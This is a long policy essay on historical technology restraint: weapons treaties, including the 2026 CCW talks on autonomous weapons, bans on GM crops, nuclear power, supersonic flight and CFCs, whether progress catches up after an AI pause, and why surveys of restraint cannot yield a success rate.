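The narrow definition probably mattered most in getting militaries to agree. Armies depended on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol excludes blindness that occurs as a side effect of such uses. It also permits dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and lasers aimed at optical equipment. Armies therefore did not have to give up devices they relied on. The campaign created pressure for a rule, while the weapon's low value and the narrow definition made the rule easier for armies to accept. Nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed, because there is no case in which only one was present.

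### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines first sought a ban through the CCW too. In May 1996 its members agreed only to tighten the rules, for example by requiring that metal detectors be able to find the mines. In October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting every willing government to return to Ottawa in a little over a year and sign a complete ban. Any state that accepted this goal could attend the negotiations, where two-thirds of those present could outvote the rest. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get one, and did not join. Neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

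The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land. They report on their own progress every year, and a network of campaigners publishes its own reviews of their compliance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about nine thousand in 1999 to fewer than four thousand in 2013. The number passed six thousand in 2024, after new wars in Syria, Ukraine, Myanmar and elsewhere.

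Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded. In 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and the governments that wanted one finished a separate treaty in 2008. It exempts some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet can find a target and disarm itself. By the end of 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Again the United States, Russia and China did not join, and neither did Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023.

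Supporters of these treaties argue that the stigma they create affects even countries that have not joined. Some evidence supports this. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991 and for decades did not export them. But it began that policy before the mine ban treaty existed, and it dropped the export restriction when it supplied mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

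Russia's invasion of Ukraine also led some states to leave treaties they had joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, effective 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments said they could not give up a useful defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw while it was at war, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

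The five governments withdrew lawfully, using the six-month exit that the treaty offers. About 160 states remain, and many of them have cleared their land and will never lay another mine. Still, a ban that members leave when they feel threatened gives the least protection when they most want to use the weapon. The treaty had also bound the five states but not Russia, their neighbor and most likely enemy, which had never joined.

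### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats in the CCW have been discussing autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, since 2014. These weapons can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three years of informal meetings before members created a formal group of government experts in 2016. Progress was slow, and the group could not agree on a report for the 2021 review conference. In 2023 members gave it three more years to work out the "elements" of a possible instrument. The disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will recorded that the members' 2025 annual meeting lasted a total of 31 minutes.

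On 4 September 2026 the experts finally adopted a report by consensus. According to 日本時事新聞, they asked governments to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the kinds of target and the area and length of an operation, and make it possible to switch the weapons off where feasible. They also said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. They had not agreed on the two bans it wants most, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior nobody can predict.

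The report's definition does not cover weapons where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time, which leaves out a good deal of military AI. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) reports that the United States used AI to select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, and that one of them was a girls' school where more than 168 people died. If an officer approved each of those strikes, the definition would not cover the AI that suggested them.

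Most governments want a treaty on AI weapons. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China abstained. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so the vote overstates support for a binding treaty. During the November conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favored a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

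The American government argued for voluntary rules on autonomous weapons in a working paper of 4 November. It said governments could revise such rules as technology changed and apply them without waiting for ratification, that autonomy used well could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia held that the existing law of war covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted members to negotiate a new protocol quickly. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version of their plan.

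| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A voluntary instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Group of seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking. The talks on autonomous weapons moved to closed informal meetings, and members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that they spent hours on a few words before reaching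 a deal after four in the morning on 21 November.

The conference endorsed the elements from September and gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons based on them. It did not ban the weapons, pause their development or open treaty negotiations, and its decision does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument is to set out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how governments should implement that law. The experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days in each of 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members' meeting in 2028.

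This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts will now write a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A single government can still block the experts' report or the members' later decision on it. Løvold points out that the CCW last produced a protocol in 2003.

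A ban on blinding lasers passed under the same consensus rule in 1995, but armies could give those weapons up without losing much. Autonomous weapons are much more attractive, since a drone that picks its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Activists quoted by ABC News say that armies have already used such drones in a few places, although not widely. A narrow definition that everyone can accept is also harder to write, because the feature that worries people also makes the weapons useful. Compliance with even the ICRC's two prohibitions would be difficult to check, as the difference between a drone that needs a human's approval and one that does not may be a line of code.

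Frustrated governments could do what Canada and Norway did. Max Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), urges them to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". A majority could probably finish a treaty there within a couple of years. The treaty might discourage some companies and smaller armies from using the weapons, but the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan would then be bound while its neighbors' weapons remained unregulated. Finland and Poland made much the same complaint about landmines.

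## What happened when commercially valuable technologies were stopped?

Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because they had little use for them. A ban on something people want to buy is harder to keep, because companies lose sales and customers lose a useful product. Governments have still imposed such bans. European countries stopped approving genetically modified crops, Germany closed its nuclear power plants, the United States barred supersonic airliners from flying over land, and nearly every country stopped making the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. These restrictions lasted from about five years to more than fifty, and the losses they caused also varied widely.

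### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s, companies began to sell large amounts of maize, soybeans and cotton genetically modified to survive a weedkiller or poison insects. It was a bad time to bring these crops to Europe, because "mad cow" disease had damaged trust in the food industry and protesters were tearing up field trials.

To be approved in the European Union, a new genetically modified crop needed a risk assessment and the support of a large majority of member governments. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food chain. Seven other governments promised only to be very cautious, but together the twelve could easily deny any crop its majority. Applications stalled, and the EU approved no new genetically modified crop between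 late 1998 and the spring of 2004.

The governments had little scientific support for such a broad halt. In 2001 the European Commission summarized 81 research projects that it had funded over fifteen years, at a cost of €70 million, and reported no new risks beyond the usual uncertainties of plant breeding. The EU's own scientific advisers had also judged several of the waiting crops safe. However, British farm trials published in 2003 found fewer wild plants and insects in fields of weedkiller-resistant beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the ordinary crops, though fields of modified maize had more than fields of ordinary maize. These results supported restricting particular crops rather than halting all approvals.

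Many opponents had concerns other than safety. As Herzog and Parson describe, some distrusted large seed companies, some expected the crops to widen the gap in power between rich and poor countries, and some objected on moral principle. Some European farmers also had an economic interest in keeping the crops out. More safety research could not have satisfied all these people. Herzog and Parson suspect that the halt instead reduced the conflict by exhausting both sides.

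The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. American officials estimated that their farmers were losing about $300 million a year in maize exports. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium on approvals, despite its denials, and had caused "undue delay". The panel also ruled against several countries that had banned EU-approved crops without adequate risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. Approvals had already resumed by the time of the ruling, and none of the three complainants ever imposed trade sanctions.

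The ruling did little to get genetically modified crops planted. In 2015 the EU let each country forbid their cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that they were unsafe. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so that year. European farmers commercially grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and nearly all of it is in Spain and Portugal.

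The EU is now loosening its rules for plants made with newer gene-editing techniques, which its highest court had placed under the old rules in 2018. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a regulation that divides these plants into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants with a few changes that breeders could have produced conventionally will count as ordinary plants once officials have checked them. Those with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorization. Parliament insisted that the easier category exclude plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, as most older modified crops do (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*).

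The new rules will apply from about mid-2028. Opponents accuse Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Some supporters think the reform is too limited. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, points out that the reform offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

### Nuclear power

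No federal law banned nuclear power in the United States, but no one began building a reactor there between 1978 and 2013. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes the halt to safety regulators adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic.

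The nuclear licensing system made investment risky. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars before learning whether it could switch the reactor on. A Long Island utility finished the Shoreham plant for about $6 billion, roughly eighty times the first estimate. It never ran the plant commercially, because the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning.

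But regulation was only one cause. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities had canceled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" expenses such as supervising workers. Some of those expenses may themselves have come from changing safety rules, so the causes are hard to separate. Congress later combined the two licences into one, yet the first two reactors licensed this way, at Vogtle in Georgia, still cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion.

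In 1976, California adopted a formal moratorium on new nuclear plants, which lasts until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because states may judge whether a plant makes economic sense, even though only the federal government may regulate its radiation safety. Fifty years after California passed the law, the country still has no permanent disposal site for this waste.

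Germany's nuclear phase-out was an outright ban that began as a pause. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and they never restarted. That summer parliament set closing dates for the rest, and the last three closed in April 2023. The government later agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

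*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. It found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, 1,100 a year according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that the phase-out was worthwhile only if one greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

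*Implications of Energy and CO2 Emission Changes in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima Accident* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019) estimated that the two countries could have avoided 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 28,000 deaths by 2017 if they had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Defenders of the German policy reply that the promise to close the reactors helped win support for wind and solar power. Coal generation in Germany has fallen well below its 2011 level. It would probably have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running, but nobody can be sure how much renewable power Germany would have built in that case.

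The worldwide estimates are much less reliable. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an economics working paper, links the 1986 accident to construction delays in democracies, which kept older and less safe plants in use longer. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the economists calculated that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer plants and the loss of 318 million years of life in democracies, 141 million of them in the United States. These figures assume that the earlier growth in construction would have continued. The American figure is especially doubtful because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* disagrees, as its title indicates, but it also cites a finding that replacing all American reactors with coal plants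 would have caused thousands more deaths a year.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test whether residents would get used to them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorization.

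The US ban on supersonic flight over land only partly explains the lack of supersonic airliners. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971. In January 1973, before the ban, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French airliner, which used a lot of fuel and was expensive to run. Only fourteen Concordes carried paying passengers. They flew from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and had no successor. But the ban did keep any later design from flying profitable routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

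The FAA's speed limit also discouraged companies from making quieter supersonic aircraft. The agency limited speed instead of noise because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, so even a silent supersonic airliner would have been illegal on ordinary flights. The FAA foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights partly so that manufacturers could demonstrate that theirs could.

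In February 2025, Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a plane faster than sound without its shock waves reaching the ground. The pilot used a method called Mach cutoff, in which the right speed, altitude and weather bend the shock waves back upward. On 6 June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. The order allowed 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, but the agency did not release its proposal until 30 June 2026.

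The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. A boom's pressure at the ground could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The ban stays in force until the agency adopts a final rule, which it hopes to do by mid-2027. Manufacturers also need separate rules on noise near airports, and the FAA does not expect anyone to seek approval for a new airliner before those exist. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress was considering its own bill in August.

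Better technology made this reversal possible, but it does not explain the timing, because NASA had tested Mach cutoff years before Boom did. Trump also meant his order to put the United States ahead of foreign competitors.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The industry fought regulation for more than a decade, but in 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, endorsed international limits. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their CFC use.

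DuPont could change its mind without risking much revenue, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of it. It also had promising substitutes, although none was ready to replace CFCs in every use. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal. A ban therefore created a market that DuPont was well placed to supply. American companies also had a reason to support a treaty, because they expected Congress or the courts to restrict them anyway and a treaty would restrict their foreign competitors too.

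This can make DuPont's decision look more calculated than it was. The company had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In March 1988, after scientists reported that ozone was thinning over much of the world, it finally promised to end production entirely. The likely profits made the decision easier, but without the scientific evidence DuPont would probably have gone on selling CFCs.

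The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them. A company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting to members from there.

India and China, which expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, objected that rich countries had caused the damage. The Protocol already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added a fund to pay their additional cost of switching to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both did. The fund has since spent several billion dollars, and every country now belongs to the Protocol.

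Production of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol has fallen by about 99 percent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born by the end of this century. The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Some substitutes are too, and members agreed in 2016 to reduce those.

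Some people still broke the rules. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and a larger violation became public in 2018. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al.) found that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam factories that used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

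The next year, *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al.) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level. Monitors could catch this violation because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and drifts across borders. Even so, it went on for about six years, and there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest of the emissions.

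### Displacement abroad

A ban can send an activity abroad instead of ending it. Europeans grow very little genetically modified food, but each year they import roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. Research moved abroad as well. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops solely for the European market.

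Nuclear construction has shifted to other countries too. The International Energy Agency found that 48 of the 52 reactors begun since 2017 used Chinese or Russian designs. But other countries have not necessarily taken over the inventing. AI Impacts notes that two of China's most unusual reactors revive older Western projects. The first, an experimental molten-salt reactor, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969, and the second descends from a German reactor that closed in 1988.

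Supersonic travel had fewer opportunities to move to other countries, since many of them also restricted sonic booms over land and few companies could afford to build such an aircraft. Because of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund, little production of ozone-depleting chemicals moved abroad.

### Lost benefits

The harm from a ban depends heavily on what people use instead. German power companies burned more coal in place of nuclear power, and coal pollution kills people every year. Refrigerator makers switched to chemicals that worked nearly as well as CFCs. The ban on supersonic flight probably did little harm by comparison, because the flights would mainly have saved a few hours for passengers who could pay high fares.

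Estimates for genetically modified crops rely on countries that adopted them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, so European farmers would probably have gained less than the average. Europe's policy may also have done harm outside Europe. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid, partly because its government worried that the grain would spread and endanger farm exports to Europe.

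### Whether progress catches up

A common objection to a temporary pause on AI is that a sudden jump in capabilities would follow. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and society would have less time to adjust than if progress had been steady. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no clear case of overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers kept developing jet engines for military aircraft. When drivers put jet engines in cars in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. An online discussion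 of the paper raised the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the navies of other great powers did not follow the same pattern.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why technologies rarely catch up after being stopped. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors lose interest, and talented people choose other careers. Important inputs may also improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying them. Even supporters of nuclear power, who hope lighter regulation could bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, do not expect to recover all the progress the industry might have made since then.

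This evidence is fairly weak, because governments have seldom banned a valuable technology and then lifted the ban completely. The argument about inputs also depends on what an AI pause would cover. If companies had to stop training new models but could still sell access to existing ones, they would keep buying chips, and chip makers would have reason to keep improving them. AI would then be more like the land speed record, where demand from other buyers kept engines improving.

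Catching up is also easier after a local ban than after a worldwide one. Boom's test aircraft flew only slightly faster than sound, about half as fast as Concorde flew more than fifty years earlier, and no foreign company has a supersonic airliner that American airlines could buy. European farmers, by contrast, may be able to plant some gene-edited crops soon after the new rules apply, because companies elsewhere already sell such plants or have them in advanced development, including low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes.

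## How often has restraint worked, and how reliable is the record?

Most of the bans and pauses described so far are famous, and famous cases are a poor guide to how often people hold back a technology they could have pursued. A few researchers have collected as many cases as they can find, but we can't calculate a success rate from their lists, mainly because of how the cases were selected.

### Maas's survey

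Matthijs Maas has compiled the longest list of possible cases of restraint. In online comments, he described it as a preliminary collection of about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed "much further analysis". A technology could qualify if people had delayed it, refused to develop it, or abandoned it after development. He also rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case might transfer to advanced AI, though he acknowledged these ratings were subjective.

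Many of the causes Maas gives in Verfassungsblog for technologies being delayed or not pursued have little to do with caution. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic rivalry delayed India's nuclear weapons. Early AI researchers put their money and attention into symbolic methods, which may have held back neural networks for decades. In other cases, officials considered a technology and rejected it, as a Soviet committee did with a planned national computer network. Maas thinks real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases.

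His count of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, most of them abandoned, looks most like a success rate. Ten countries are known to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which gave its bombs up, so roughly 68 to 74 percent of the programs stopped before building one. But the count combines governments that built secret plants with governments that only discussed the idea and gave up little by dropping it. Some governments also didn't choose to stop. Iraq's program ended because of its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

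### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower set of cases, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes the flying shuttle and companies that drop a product to protect themselves. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study.

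AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases. One is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
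| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm they allow, but not for benefits they prevent |

The same page also names more than a dozen plausible cases that nobody at AI Impacts had investigated, from fracking to airships.

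The estimates are very rough, and they measure benefits to society rather than anyone's incentive to pursue the technology. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases, and leaves open whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The geoengineering figure is also mostly a forecast, so nobody has yet given up most of that value.

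### Can a few countries stop an industry?

Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, argues that regulation in a few innovative countries can halt an industry's progress almost everywhere. Most of an industry's inventing happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and suppliers have gathered over many years. If regulators crush such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Countries that ignore international norms rarely attract inventors, and they can easily copy a technology only after someone else has finished it. Heninger concludes that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, and that a long halt would not require a global police state.

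Heninger supports this with examples rather than a count, and several come from his own case studies. He points out that countries still build nuclear reactors based on designs from before 1970. The basic types are that old, but engineers have changed their safety systems a good deal. He also cites COVID-19 vaccines. Russia and China approved theirs before Western countries did, but he says they worked less well because the best medical research stayed in the West. The main Chinese vaccines were broadly less effective. This is less clear for Russia's, whose developers reported about 92 percent effectiveness in a trial that outside scientists questioned.

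Small drones are a counterexample to Heninger's argument. Until 2016 American companies needed individual permission to fly them commercially, and by then DJI, a company in Shenzhen, dominated the world market. DJI's success probably owed more to cheap manufacturing than to American rules. Still, Heninger's argument is strongest when no strong second cluster exists, and AI already has one in China.

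### Cases that nobody recorded

Restraint is easy to miss. A company that cancels a project early has no reason to announce it, and a military may keep a cancelled project secret. Some scientists never apply for a grant because they expect a refusal. Maas therefore thinks his survey may undercount cases of restraint.

The record is even less reliable for the distant past. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on which historical societies count as evidence about technology, Maas gives the example of wooden towers that the Kushan built in the second century in what is now Peshawar. They stood 400 to 700 feet tall, but lightning burned them down, and historians can only guess what they looked like. A machine that an inventor sketched and then abandoned would be even easier to lose track of.

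Recent AI projects are easier to study, but most abandoned systems still leave little trace. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found only 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned a system. In 85 percent of these, people were already using the system. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five others that they thought their organizations should have abandoned.

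The reasons for stopping AI projects differed greatly between the database and the survey. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database but to only three of the 17 in the survey, where technical difficulties came up in 14. Neither group is representative, since the database collects controversies and the survey was small. Still, ethics could appear to stop most AI projects or hardly matter, depending on which source one used. Historians of older technologies usually can't make this comparison because they have only the public account.

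### Cases that were not restraint

Counting technologies that would have failed anyway can also make restraint look more successful than it was. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people wanted it. He also points out that nobody has made weather modification useful to an army. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programs of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it.

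*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an earlier list of valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. It includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, with the caveat that "maybe these just aren't useful". It also includes the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban surely discouraged research. But nearly two decades after regulators lifted it, no company had a licensed vaccine, so the science may have been as large an obstacle as the ban.

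Grace also describes a delay that nobody wanted. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She takes this as evidence that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people assume. That inference is fair, but the example also weakens the case for restraint. Penicillin went undeveloped for eleven years without any opponents, despite its value, so when a controversial technology is delayed, its opponents may not have caused the delay.

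Some well-known bans may not have happened the way they are usually described. Sandberg considers the Ottoman ban on printing doubtful, because there is little evidence of a comprehensive ban and European writers may have exaggerated it to explain why the empire seemed backward. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians have found that Japanese villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals.

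Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Because either mistake is possible, judging each case requires evidence of what the people involved believed at the time.

### A test for a true case

A case should count as restraint only if the technology was feasible, tempting, and stopped mainly by a decision to avoid harm or wrongdoing. A technology was feasible if people could have built it or had good reason to think they could, and tempting if a particular company, government or person expected a net benefit from pursuing it. The third condition is the hardest to check, because it requires a judgment about what would have happened without the decision. The best evidence is what happened in places without the restriction, or after it weakened. For example, research on geoengineering was close to taboo until a leading climate journal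 published an essay on it in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years, which suggests that the taboo had been holding scientists back.

Challenge trials pass this test, with some reservations. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, on 25 germs, so the method was feasible. In 2021 British scientists deliberately exposed 36 volunteers to the COVID-19 virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison* reports that about 40,000 people from 165 countries had signed up to volunteer. Governments had an enormous incentive to get a vaccine even a few weeks sooner. Drug companies had less, since they could not easily have captured the value of an earlier vaccine.

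Ethical rules seem to be the main reason challenge trials are rare, and a company that defied them would probably have lost its standing in medicine. For COVID-19, though, Morrison, whose organization recruited the volunteers, also blames the state of the science and the timing. Scientists needed months to prepare a suitable stock of the virus, and ordinary trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease. Ethical objections therefore account for only part of the trillions of dollars in the AI Impacts estimate.

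Early electric cars are not evidence that people can restrain a technology, because nobody decided that society should do without them. Maas can still reasonably include them in a survey of delays. More than a third of the cars that American manufacturers built in 1900 were electric, so they were feasible, and companies clearly hoped to profit from them. Maas attributes their decline to culture, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Culture probably played some part, as manufacturers did market electric cars to women. But the batteries were heavy and gave a short range, few rural homes had electricity, and Ford cut the price of its petrol-driven Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s. The electric starter, introduced in 1912, also removed the need to crank a petrol engine by hand. Even if the cultural explanation were entirely right, it would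 only show that customers preferred another product.

### Why the lists give no success rate

Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes, and these lists consist mostly of apparent successes. Suppose, for illustration, that people tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 20, a true rate of 20 percent. A researcher who finds all 20 successes but only a quarter of the 80 failures will calculate a rate of 20 out of 40, or 50 percent. One who finds every failure but only half the successes will calculate 10 out of 90, or 11 percent. Nobody knows how many successes or failures are missing from the real lists, so researchers can't correct for the gaps.

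Sandberg includes failures, such as Canada's long ban on margarine and attempts in the US Congress to outlaw video recorders. But he chose his examples as illustrations, so the proportion of failures among them is not evidence of how often restraint fails.

There is also no agreement on what counts as a single case. Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops could be one case or more than twenty, depending on whether one counts the European Union or its member countries. Neighboring countries copy one another, so twenty national bans are much weaker evidence than twenty independent decisions would be.

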